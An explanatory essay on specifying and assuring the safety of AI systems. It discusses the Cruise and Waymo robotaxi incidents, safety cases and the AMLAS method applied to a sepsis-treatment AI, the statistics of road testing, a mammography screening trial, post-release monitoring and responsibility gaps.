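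The car would probably have stayed where it was if only one of these errors had occurred. Exponent identified the mistaken detection of a side collision as the root cause and the map as a contributing factor. It also found that the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently, but that this did not affect the response after the collision, because the rule treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a possible person.

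The rule itself was incomplete, because it let the car drive on after a side impact even when the software responded as though it had hit a person. Someone hit by the side of a car can also end up under its wheels. The rule protected people from the danger of a stationary car but had no condition to protect the person the car had just hit. A requirement to locate that person before moving the car would have prevented the dragging, even with both the position and the map wrong. Koopman recommends such a requirement, along with a short wait for remote staff. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then.

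A human driver wouldn't need a written rule to investigate an impact before driving on. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have known that there had been some sort of impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating". The Cruise car finally stopped because of a rule meant for a different problem. The body of the woman it was dragging resisted the car's movement and a wheel began to spin, so the measured wheel speeds no longer agreed. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

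It is harder to say whether the car should have avoided hitting her in the first place. Almost five seconds before the impact, its software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It checked whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, but did not consider what would happen if they hit each other. The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. Braking at that instant would have prevented the impact, but the car sent its first braking command about half a second later. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have stopped in time either. Koopman objects that the analysis switches between judging the car as an expert robot and as an ordinary person. He also criticises the car for speeding up from about 5 to 13 miles an hour while the woman was still crossing its lane, because the software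 predicted that she would be gone in time.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. By then, California had suspended its permits, accusing the company of failing to tell officials about the dragging.

### Waymo and the stopped school bus

Under Texas law, drivers approaching a stopped school bus must stop and remain stopped if the bus is showing its flashing red lights and the stop sign that swings out from its side. They have to wait even when the road looks clear, because a child may step out from behind the bus at any moment.

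To follow this law, a car must distinguish a school bus from other large vehicles, detect whether its signals are on, and work out whether the law applies to its own lane. It must do this in low sun and rain, and sometimes with a lorry blocking its view. The word "remain" is difficult too, because other rules still apply while the car waits. For instance, a driver should not block a bus that is trying to pull out, and should make way for a fire engine. People rarely notice a conflict between these rules because they know what each is for.

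According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Alphabet's robotaxi company designed its cars both to stop for school buses and to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which included school buses. If the software classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, the car could drive on to clear the road while the bus's signals were still active.

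Both features had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions, and deployed it widely in mid-September. With the new method, the software sometimes determined that a car was blocking the bus when the car should have kept waiting. The specification had never given waiting for the children priority over making way for the bus, but this omission had no visible effect until Waymo changed another part of the system, so testing the stopping rule on the old software would not have revealed it.

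According to School Bus Fleet, in one early case in Atlanta, a Waymo car steered around the front of a school bus as children got off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, opened an evaluation in October 2025. It thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. That month, Waymo's engineers found that the software put moving out of the way ahead of staying still for an active school bus, and they installed a correction in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December, the company formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

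Austin's school district recorded 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles and Atlanta's recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In a letter described by The Robot Report, the Austin district said that one car had passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. It also said that five of the incidents came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

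### After the software update

Automated cars continued to pass stopped school buses in 2026, and at least one case had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about an empty Waymo car in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The car was travelling in the opposite direction to a school bus on an undivided road, and it was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

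The November correction could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped and was not trying to get out of the bus's way. Waymo's system passed the uncertain judgement to a person, as Uber's had in Tempe, but Waymo's remote agent was more than a thousand miles away and had to rely on what the car sent. The investigators have not yet explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. A safer rule might have required the car to wait until it detected that the signals were off, whatever the agent said, but a car following that rule might wait behind a parked school bus indefinitely.

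Another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy, and the investigators added the case to their inquiry. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour further and has received no citations since March.

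The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the correction was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there had been 10 incidents in those two months and 20 in the following year (invented figures), two thirds would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from five to fewer than two. Any later incident still shows that something remained wrong, and the January case suggests that the update corrected only one of several kinds of failure.

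A recall query could lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding of a defect. The separate NTSB investigation was also still open in November. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Restricting where and when the cars drive

If engineers can't specify safe behaviour for every condition, they can restrict the conditions in which the system operates. Burton and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce the complexity of the operational domain. A system with a driver to fall back on may operate only on certain stretches of motorway, in certain weather and without overtaking. Driverless cars may operate only in parts of a city for which the company has detailed maps and test data.

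Waymo has twice in 2026 restricted when or where its cars drive while it worked on a permanent remedy. On 20 April, an empty car detected a flood that might be impassable on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. It slowed down but still drove into the water. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, states that the company restricted driving that same day at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. In June, Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. According to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could update the software.

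Restricting where and when a robotaxi drives is quick, and it doesn't depend on the software recognising the hazard. But as Burton and colleagues point out, the company gives up part of what it set out to build. A robotaxi that avoids freeways makes many trips slower, and one that stops running in heavy rain is unavailable when people most want a ride.

The restriction also needs its own specification of how much rain makes a flood likely, which roads are at risk, and what a car should do if a storm starts during a trip. Uber had limited its tests in Tempe to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 miles an hour, and weather without heavy rain or snow. These limits did not exclude darkness, and Herzberg's crossing fell within all of them.

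The remedy works best for hazards that a company can locate in advance. A construction zone may stay in one place for months, but no company can predict where another car will throw a pedestrian into the next lane, as the Nissan did. School buses are an intermediate case because they run on streets all over a city, but at predictable times. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving when students were being picked up and dropped off. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email on behalf of NHTSA, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. The car that passed the bus on 12 January was on the road at 7:55 on a school morning, so Waymo had evidently not withdrawn its cars at those times by then.

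Suspending service twice a day would have removed the danger Waymo's cars posed to those students. But the suspensions would have fallen in the busiest commuting hours, when many passengers would have travelled with a human driver instead. The overall effect on road safety depends on how safely Waymo's cars drive compared with those drivers.

### Crash rates beside human drivers

The published comparisons of injury rates favour Waymo by a wide margin. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compares the company's driverless service over that distance with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries per mile, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The data end in January 2025, before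 the school-bus problem appeared and before much of the fleet's growth.

Comparisons of crash rates between Waymo's cars and human drivers call for some caution because the company is involved in them and because driving conditions are difficult to match. For example, Waymo can keep its cars off roads that are likely to flood, whereas the human figures include people who drive on them. Many minor crashes by human drivers are also never reported to the police, so researchers have to estimate their number. These problems could change the size of Waymo's advantage, but they would have to be very large to remove it.

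The figures apply only to Waymo. Uber's car in Tempe was a test vehicle with an operator, and Cruise used different software. The San Francisco crash was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, but a single event is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one injury in 200 million miles to more than one in a million. Deaths are rarer still, which is why it takes so many test miles to show that a car is safe.

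A system can also have a good crash rate despite a serious gap in its specification. None of the school-bus violations that Waymo reported in its recall involved a collision, so a comparison of injuries would not include them. The cars received 12 citations in about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles at the rate of driving NHTSA gave. The rate per mile is low partly because very few of those miles took a car past a bus that was loading children. The share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally would be more useful than citations per mile, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published it.

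It is also unclear whether human drivers are better at stopping for school buses. On 12 January, six vehicles, including one of Waymo's, passed the bus in Austin. Four passed before the Waymo vehicle moved off, and another followed it. Waymo says that before deciding on the recall, it looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

Human drivers make errors for different reasons, whereas all 3,067 of Waymo's recalled vehicles had the same conflict between two rules. An update that introduces such a conflict can affect every school route in several cities within weeks. Shared software also lets a company correct every car in under two weeks, as Waymo did in November 2025, if its engineers have found all the causes.

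## Arguing that a system is safe without a full specification

Waymo's cars drove for weeks with two conflicting rules before its engineers found the conflict. Even careful engineers are unlikely to list every such conflict in advance, so a developer has to decide whether to release a system knowing that its specification is incomplete. In safety-critical industries, engineers often justify such a decision with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

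### What goes into a safety case

The developers of the drip program might claim that it is safe for advising nurses on one surgical ward. They could support this with test results showing that the program calculates correctly and calibration records showing that the blood-pressure cuffs are accurate enough. They would also have to claim that when a patient holds more fluid than the chart suggests, the nurse will notice before she changes the drip. The specification still leaves out swollen legs, but readers of the safety case can see that the nurse has to make up for the omission, and can ask whether she has time to do so.

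Habli and colleagues value safety cases partly for this reason, and quote a Health Foundation report which found that writing one "helps expose existing implicit assumptions". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about deployment in a given context. A safety case written for the surgical ward may therefore fail on a kidney ward, even though the software is identical.

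A safety case can also become out of date on the ward it was written for. Habli and colleagues point out that an AI system changes how the people around it work, which can invalidate the assumptions in the case. If the drip program is usually right, nurses may stop checking legs. Developers can't judge the safety of an advisory system from the software alone, because it depends on what the clinician does with the advice. Habli and colleagues therefore want developers to keep revising the case with evidence from use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later proposal from the same university, also covers the whole system.

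A newer worry is that people may produce safety cases without understanding them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, observe that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system. Developers now work under more time pressure, and AI can write documents that look coherent even though nobody has thought them through. Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves a system should have to explain the safety argument, predict what would follow if parts of it changed, and list what they do not understand. They tried the method on two scenarios but have not yet tested whether it reveals how much a decision-maker understands.

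### Four safety rules for the AI Clinician

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Engineers begin with the harm the whole system could do in its setting and work back to requirements on the component. They then collect evidence that the component meets those requirements, drawing on the data, the training, the tests and the use of the system, and return to an earlier step if it does not. According to the University of York, where researchers developed AMLAS, its users include a team building small satellites to detect wildfires.

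In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician. The team included safety engineers and some of the system's designers. They had no agreed standard of good sepsis treatment and no realistic simulator for finding safe limits, so they drew on the literature and expert clinicians to define clearly bad treatments. This is often easier than defining good treatment, because doctors who disagree about the best dose may still agree that a certain dose is dangerous.

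They chose four hazardous scenarios, covering too little and too much of each treatment. Two of them use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a guide to how full the circulation is. Festor and colleagues call it a poor guide but the closest one available in the data. The table gives blood pressures as averages over the heartbeat, and all pressures in millimetres of mercury.

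| Hazard | Patients covered | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| Too much vasopressor | Blood pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| No fluid for a patient who probably needs it | Blood pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.9%) |
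| Too much fluid | Blood pressure 75 or more, over 10 litres more fluid in than out, central venous pressure 15 or more | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI Clinician. They kept the original reward of 100 points for survival and minus 100 for death, and subtracted 30 points whenever a decision in the records matched one of the hazards.

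The penalty doesn't forbid the unsafe decisions. Ignoring discounting, a rise of 15 percentage points in a patient's chance of survival adds 30 points to the expected reward, which offsets the penalty for breaking a rule once. The retrained system should therefore still break a rule once if it estimates from its data that doing so raises the chance of survival by more than that. Festor and colleagues reached 30 by trial and error because it was enough to change the system's advice, not because anyone had decided what gain in survival would justify an unsafe decision. They used the same figure for all four hazards, although these are unlikely to be equally dangerous.

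The records contained 984,269 decision points. Doctors made one of the unsafe decisions at 21,489 of them, or 2.2 per cent. (The rows in the table add up to 1,000 more, presumably because one decision can match two hazards.) Across the same records, the original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 unsafe decisions and the retrained version 18,929, which is 12 per cent fewer than the doctors.

### What the reduction is worth

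Festor and colleagues trained the system with a penalty for four kinds of decision and then counted how often it made them in its training data. The count fell from 20,079 to 18,929, which shows that the penalty changed the advice in the intended direction. The fall can't show that patients would do better. The researchers say they did not assess patients' outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions because past records make these hard to estimate.

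The change is also fairly small, since the system its developers call "safe" still made 88 per cent as many unsafe choices as the doctors. If the retrained version still grouped patients into states, as the original did, that may be one reason. Suppose a tenth of the patients in some state have a blood pressure below 55 and the rest are just above it. The average penalty for withholding treatment in that state is then only 3 points, and the system may still recommend withholding it from all of them. A separate check that blocked any recommendation matching a hazard would have removed every unsafe choice. But its designers would have had to specify what to recommend instead, and the check would also have blocked any justified exceptions.

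Off-policy evaluation gave the original system a score of 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. Festor and colleagues concluded that the rules had reduced performance only slightly, and noted that a lower score was expected for the retrained system because only its score included penalties. As in 2018, however, the scores are hard to believe. They imply that about half the doctors' patients died, far more than in the original Boston data, and that the original system would have saved almost everyone, so they are weak evidence that the new rules did no harm.

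The rules also leave out many hazards. The rule against too much fluid applies only above ten litres, so it does not cover the man with swollen legs, who has taken in two litres more than he has lost. Festor and colleagues say a fully developed system should also account for other hazards, including giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. They left two parts of AMLAS, managing the data and testing the system in the field, to other work.

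### Poor care or a poor rule

Festor and colleagues describe the four kinds of decision as "obviously" dangerous. Yet when a patient's blood pressure was below 55, doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid 53.7 per cent of the time. Either intensive-care doctors at a leading teaching hospital neglected an obvious danger that often, or the rule left out something they knew.

Some low blood pressure probably went untreated because of neglect or clinical inertia. But Festor and colleagues found that it was more often left untreated in patients who had less organ failure, had lower lactate and were not sedated. They suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. They also think that, despite attempts to exclude them, the records still included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. The rule counts that decision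 as unsafe even though it was humane.

The other hazards vary in the same way. Doctors gave patients with high blood pressure the highest vasopressor doses only 2.5 per cent of the time, about as often as we would expect for a real mistake. Even a rule against this has exceptions, since doctors may deliberately raise the blood pressure of a patient with bleeding around the brain to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries.

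Untreated low blood pressure accounts for about 70 per cent of the doctors' unsafe decisions in the table, so the comparison with the AI Clinician depends mostly on the least well-supported rule. If many of those decisions were sound, a system that makes fewer of them may be recommending treatment for people who don't need it. The retrained version did recommend low doses of vasopressor more often. A panel of doctors could read the full notes for a random sample of the 15,630 decisions and judge how many were justified. Without such a review, we can't tell from the figure of 12 per cent whether the system's advice is safer or just more aggressive.

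The exercise was still useful because Festor and colleagues published each hazard with its threshold, its frequency and their doubts about it, whereas the 2018 paper gave critics a single score to argue about. A doctor who knows no reinforcement learning can read the low-pressure rule and say when it is wrong.

### Causal models and arguments that others can challenge

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) propose a wider programme for systems that nobody can fully specify, in which engineers model what causes danger in the environment, invite rebuttal of their safety arguments, and keep checking the system in use. They claim only that these additions may go some way towards closing the gap with conventional systems.

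Causal models help engineers decide what to test. Suppose a car's software misses more pedestrians in winter. The cause might be darkness or bulky coats. If it is darkness, developers can test the software on summer nights, but if it is coats, the software would pass that test and still miss pedestrians in December. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and colleagues (2026) propose causal models that a computer can check, intended for any safety-critical field. The models combine causes with probabilities and fixed constraints to define the circumstances in which a system can operate safely.

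A causal diagram of sepsis treatment might have helped the AI Clinician's designers. If they had drawn arrows from swollen legs to both the doctor's choice of dose and the patient's survival, they would have seen that comparing doses in the records could be misleading. But a cause that nobody thinks of will be missing from both the diagram and the specification.

This is one reason to ask other people to look for flaws in the argument. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater, and some now record defeaters in the safety case next to the claims they apply to. For the claim that the retrained AI Clinician treats low blood pressure more safely, one defeater is that some of the untreated patients were dying. The developers would have to remove those patients from the data, show that there were too few to matter, or weaken the claim. The method needs critics who know the ward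 and developers who want to hear from them. A developer in a hurry can instead fill a safety case with weak objections and answer them all.

### How far a car has to drive

Replacing these arguments with testing would take millions of kilometres of collision-free driving for an automated car, according to an article on the University of York's website. German crash statistics give a mean distance between collisions of 3.85 million kilometres. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car does at least as well, its developers would need about 11.6 million kilometres of driving without a collision.

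If collisions happen at random, and the mean distance between them is m, the chance of driving a distance d without one is

P(no collision) = e^(−d/m)

The developers want a test that a car no better than the target would pass at most 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−d/m) to 0.05 gives d = m × ln 20, or nearly 3m. With m at 3.85 million kilometres, d is about 11.6 million kilometres.

A single collision would lengthen the test to about 18 million kilometres. Good cars would also often fail, since a car that averaged twice the target distance between collisions would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering 11.6 million kilometres without a collision. The distances are much longer for deaths. Strigini, who studies software reliability, cites a calculation by the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show a death rate of about one per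 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Large fleets have made these distances easier to cover. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were covering in late 2025, a fleet would drive 11.6 million kilometres in under four weeks and 275 million miles in less than three years. But most of that driving takes place after release, which exposes the public to the faults the test is meant to find. The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. As the York article points out, developers repeatedly build, test and fix, and strictly speaking each new version has to start again from zero. Waymo's school-bus problem, which appeared only after a software update, supports counting from zero after each change.

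Strigini concludes that developers must combine road tests with everything they knew before driving began, and that even this may not be enough. For example, if engineers can argue that an update affects only the choice of parking places, most of the earlier mileage still counts as evidence. That argument is part of a safety case and may be wrong.

### When 99.5 per cent is not enough for 98

Tests of a single component are much quicker, because developers can run thousands of images through it in minutes. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti discuss a component that needs a recall of 98 per cent and scores 99.5 per cent in its test. Recall is the share of real cases that the component finds, which doctors call sensitivity. The test score is above the target, but it may not establish that the component meets the target. The following figures, apart from the 99.5 and the 98, are invented.

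Suppose the component detected 995 of 1,000 pedestrians in the test, a recall of 99.5 per cent. Chance is unlikely to have inflated this result much, since a component with a true recall of 98 per cent would miss about 20 on average, and would miss five or fewer in less than one test in 10,000. If the test had included only 200 pedestrians and the component had missed one, the measured recall would be the same, but the true recall could plausibly be as low as 97.6 per cent.

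Even with 1,000 pedestrians, the labels may be wrong. People marked the pedestrians by eye and probably overlooked some who were small, dark or half hidden, whom software also tends to miss. If they overlooked 20 and the component missed them too, it found 995 of 1,020, or 97.5 per cent.

The test images may also differ from what a car encounters on the road. Suppose 4 per cent of the pedestrians it meets are of kinds absent from the test, such as people in wheelchairs or carrying large boxes, and the component finds only 60 per cent of them. Its recall on the road would be 0.96 × 99.5 + 0.04 × 60, or 97.9 per cent.

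Developers rarely know such figures, so they have to express their doubt as a level of confidence. If they are 90 per cent sure that the images and labels are good enough for the test to be valid, the test can make them only about 90 per cent sure that the component meets its target. Adding more images of the same kind would not raise that limit. A safety case that requires 95 per cent confidence would need better evidence about the test data, such as a second set of labels or images from another city.

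### Outcomes against specifications

A hospital lets a new doctor treat sepsis without a written statement of what she will do for every patient. It relies on her exams, supervised practice and, later, her patients' results. On this view, it is unreasonable to demand more of software, and the gaps in the AI Clinician's specification have no practical importance if patients do better with it than without it.

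Measuring outcomes has clear advantages. A trial that counts deaths will include those from causes nobody had listed as hazards, whereas Festor and colleagues could count only the four hazards they had defined. Outcomes can also settle disputes that specifications cannot. If patients with untreated low blood pressure did just as well as treated patients in a fair comparison, the rule against leaving it untreated would have to be dropped, however obvious it had seemed.

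But a good record is stronger evidence about the next case for a doctor than for software. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) notes that people are good at partly defined goals, such as driving from York to London, because they "fill in" the details as they go, while a machine that takes over the decisions lacks the context to do this. A qualified doctor will realise, without having been tested on it, that a monitor showing no pulse in a patient who is talking must be faulty, whereas the AI Clinician has only its 48 variables to work from. This argument is weaker for language models, which have picked up some of what people leave unsaid.

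Average outcomes can also hide who is harmed. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* discusses a recommendation by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, that automated vehicles should not transfer risk to vulnerable groups. If a fleet cut road deaths in a city from 100 a year to 80 but raised deaths among cyclists from 10 to 20, the fleet would be safer on average, but many people would still object. The city can make that objection only if it has specified that deaths among cyclists count separately. Someone also has to choose which outcome to measure, and that choice can leave out what people care about, as survival to day 90 did for sepsis.

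### A trial with 105,934 women

The best evidence about outcomes comes from randomised trials. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest for AI in medicine, which tested breast screening in Sweden. Two radiologists usually read each scan there, and half the women in the trial had this standard reading. For the other half, software decided whether one radiologist or two should read the scan and helped them to detect cancers. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

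The main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. On this measure the AI procedure was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set beforehand. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. That difference could be due to chance. A summary by epocrates reports that screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer in both groups.

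Because the trial assigned women to AI at random, the groups should have been alike in everything that affects cancer, including things nobody recorded. The AI Clinician's designers lacked this assurance because they relied on records of past treatment. The trial also tested the software together with the radiologists and the rule for sharing out their work, so its results include the effects of any automation bias among the radiologists. None of this required anyone to specify what a cancer looks like.

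The trial is much less informative about rare harms. If a software failure never occurred among the 53,043 women, the same calculation as for collisions shows only that its true rate is probably below 3 in 53,043, or about one in 17,700. There could still be more than 50 cases in a national programme that screened a million women. If a harm that normally affects one woman in 10,000 became twice as common with AI, we would expect about 11 cases in the AI group and 5 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

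Small groups of patients present a similar difficulty. If 1 per cent of the women had an unusual feature that confused the software, the AI group would have included about 530 of them. At the trial's overall rates, we would expect roughly one interval cancer among them. Even if the software doubled that number, nobody would notice. A safety argument can cover such a group if someone thinks of it, because developers can collect scans from several thousand women with the feature and test the software on those.

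Trials are also slow. The women joined this trial between April 2021 and December 2022, and *The Lancet* published the results on interval cancers in January 2026. A hospital that buys a newer version of the software has to argue that the results still apply to that version.

Few products have even this much evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. Such a search may miss trials that don't name the product, and some devices, such as software that sharpens an image, may not need a trial that measures deaths. But even if the true number were 30 instead of three,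 about 98 per cent of the devices would lack such evidence.

### Watching for errors after release

Hospitals could make up for some of the missing evidence by monitoring AI systems in use, but researchers have found little agreement on how. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found one guideline, which gave limited advice on what to measure. A third of the sources were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that the strongest evidence from systems in live use came from a few studies, mostly in wealthy countries and in technically advanced services such as radiology.

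Part of the difficulty is that the correct answer becomes known late or not at all. A hospital that wants to track interval cancers has to wait up to two years for them to appear. A correct sepsis alert can look false, because a patient who gets antibiotics early may never become ill enough for the alert to count as a correct prediction.

The US nonprofit ECRI has collected reports of problems with medical devices since 1972, and in August 2026 it extended its reporting network to AI tools (ECRI, 2026). Anyone who works in healthcare can report a suspected error free of charge and in confidence, even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate, tell the sender what they found, and issue public warnings if they identify a hazard. ECRI started the scheme because no central body in healthcare was tracking how often AI tools give wrong answers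 or how often those answers reach patients.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one per cent had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 per cent had not, and 35 per cent were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and the respondents may not be typical, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common errors are. The share who were unsure is more interesting, because most respondents check for errors as part of their job.

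Voluntary reports are useful for revealing new kinds of failure, and a single careful report can be enough for a warning. They cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors go unreported or how often staff use each tool. ECRI ranked poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among its patient safety concerns for 2026, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient Safety Challenge List*. The semantic gap makes the problem worse. If the AI Clinician recommended an ordinary dose of fluid for the man with swollen legs and he deteriorated, the software would have worked as specified and the staff would probably blame the sepsis.

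Hospitals can catch some of these cases by checking whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. If the safety case for the drip program assumes that nurses examine patients before changing the drip, the hospital can observe a sample of changes each month and count how often the nurse examined the patient first. A fall from 95 to 60 per cent would be a reason to act even if no patient had been harmed. This is close to what Habli and colleagues mean by keeping a safety case up to date, and it doesn't require knowing how the software works.

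Someone then has to act on what the monitoring reveals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) covers a November talk in which ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that reports of AI problems had begun to arrive. He also said that the Food and Drug Administration had contracted ECRI to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use, but he gave no timetable. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to take it offline. A bedside nurse may be able to ignore one recommendation but usually can't suspend the software for the whole unit, and someone else may have to decide when it is safe to switch it back on.

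## Responsibility and law for behaviour nobody specified

If nobody takes a faulty tool offline in time and a patient dies, the family will want to know who was to blame and who will compensate them. Burton and colleagues argue that there may be no good answer to either question, for the same three reasons behind the semantic gap. They describe a responsibility gap, in which people helped to cause a harm but none had enough control over it to deserve blame, and a liability gap, in which the victim bears a loss that someone else would normally have to pay for. The two can occur separately, because a person may owe compensation without being morally to blame, or deserve blame without owing anything.

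### Control and knowledge

On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people deserve blame for an action only if they had control over it and understood what they were doing and what was likely to follow. Ignorance that comes from negligence does not excuse them.

Burton and colleagues argue that the three causes weaken both conditions. In a complex domain, harm is more likely, and designers cannot foresee every hard choice the system will face. Because the system is also complex, even experts often cannot explain its decisions. Once people transfer decisions to it, nobody directly controls what it does. Designers would normally control it through the specification, but if they cannot express their intentions fully, the system may not behave as they intended.

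Suppose a hospital adopts the AI Clinician after a successful trial, and a doctor uses it for a man with septic shock. She examines him, finds nothing that rules out more fluid, and gives the recommended dose. The system has grouped him with patients who needed much more fluid than he does, and the fluid fills his lungs. The doctor had some control because she could have refused the advice, but she could not have known it was wrong for him. The designers knew that their system could group unlike patients, but they did not choose this dose and could not have predicted it.

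The responsibility gap is narrower for an AI system that advises doctors than for a driverless car because the doctor makes the final decision. It could widen if doctors come to rely on the advice.

### Responsibility spread among several people

One objection is that several people share responsibility in such cases, rather than nobody having it. The designers chose the reward and the inputs, hospital managers bought the system and decided how many patients each doctor would have, and officials may have approved it. Each controlled a decision that contributed to the death. After the Tempe crash, investigators blamed both the operator and Uber, although nobody at Uber had intended the car to hit a pedestrian.

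People can also deserve blame for a harm they could not predict in detail. A pharmacist who leaves a bottle of poison unlabelled is to blame if someone drinks it, even though she didn't know who would. Designers who know their system has no input for swollen legs and sell it without a warning are in much the same position.

This objection succeeds in many cases, and Burton and colleagues partly accept it when they exclude negligent ignorance. It is less convincing when everyone took reasonable care. In the example, the doctor examined her patient and the hospital waited for a trial. If the designers had also explained the system's limits, each decision would have been reasonable, and it would be hard to call them blameworthy even when taken together.

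Medicine already has deaths for which nobody is to blame, such as those from unforeseeable drug reactions. The AI case differs because a senior colleague who carelessly recommended the same dose would have been to blame. The responsibility gap therefore seems real but smaller than Burton and colleagues suggest. A hospital can also decide in advance who must investigate a death, explain it to the family and correct the system, whether or not that person deserves blame.

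### Settling hard cases in advance

Burton and colleagues propose narrowing the responsibility gap by having designers settle more of the hard cases before release, so that the system's behaviour reflects choices the designers have made. They recommend reflective equilibrium, a method taken mainly from the philosopher John Rawls. People start with judgements about particular cases and compare them with their moral principles and factual beliefs. When these conflict, they revise whichever they find least convincing, and continue until all three fit together acceptably well.

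For the car that finds an obstacle in its lane and a solid line beside it, the team might include engineers, a lawyer and experienced city drivers, none of whom would profit from a particular answer. Most think the car should cross the line if the road is clear, but one believes an automated car should never break a traffic law. An engineer points out that stopping could cause a rear-end collision, and that the sensors can't see far around a bend. The team might agree that the car may cross slowly if it can see a certain distance ahead and must otherwise wait, which engineers can write into a specification.

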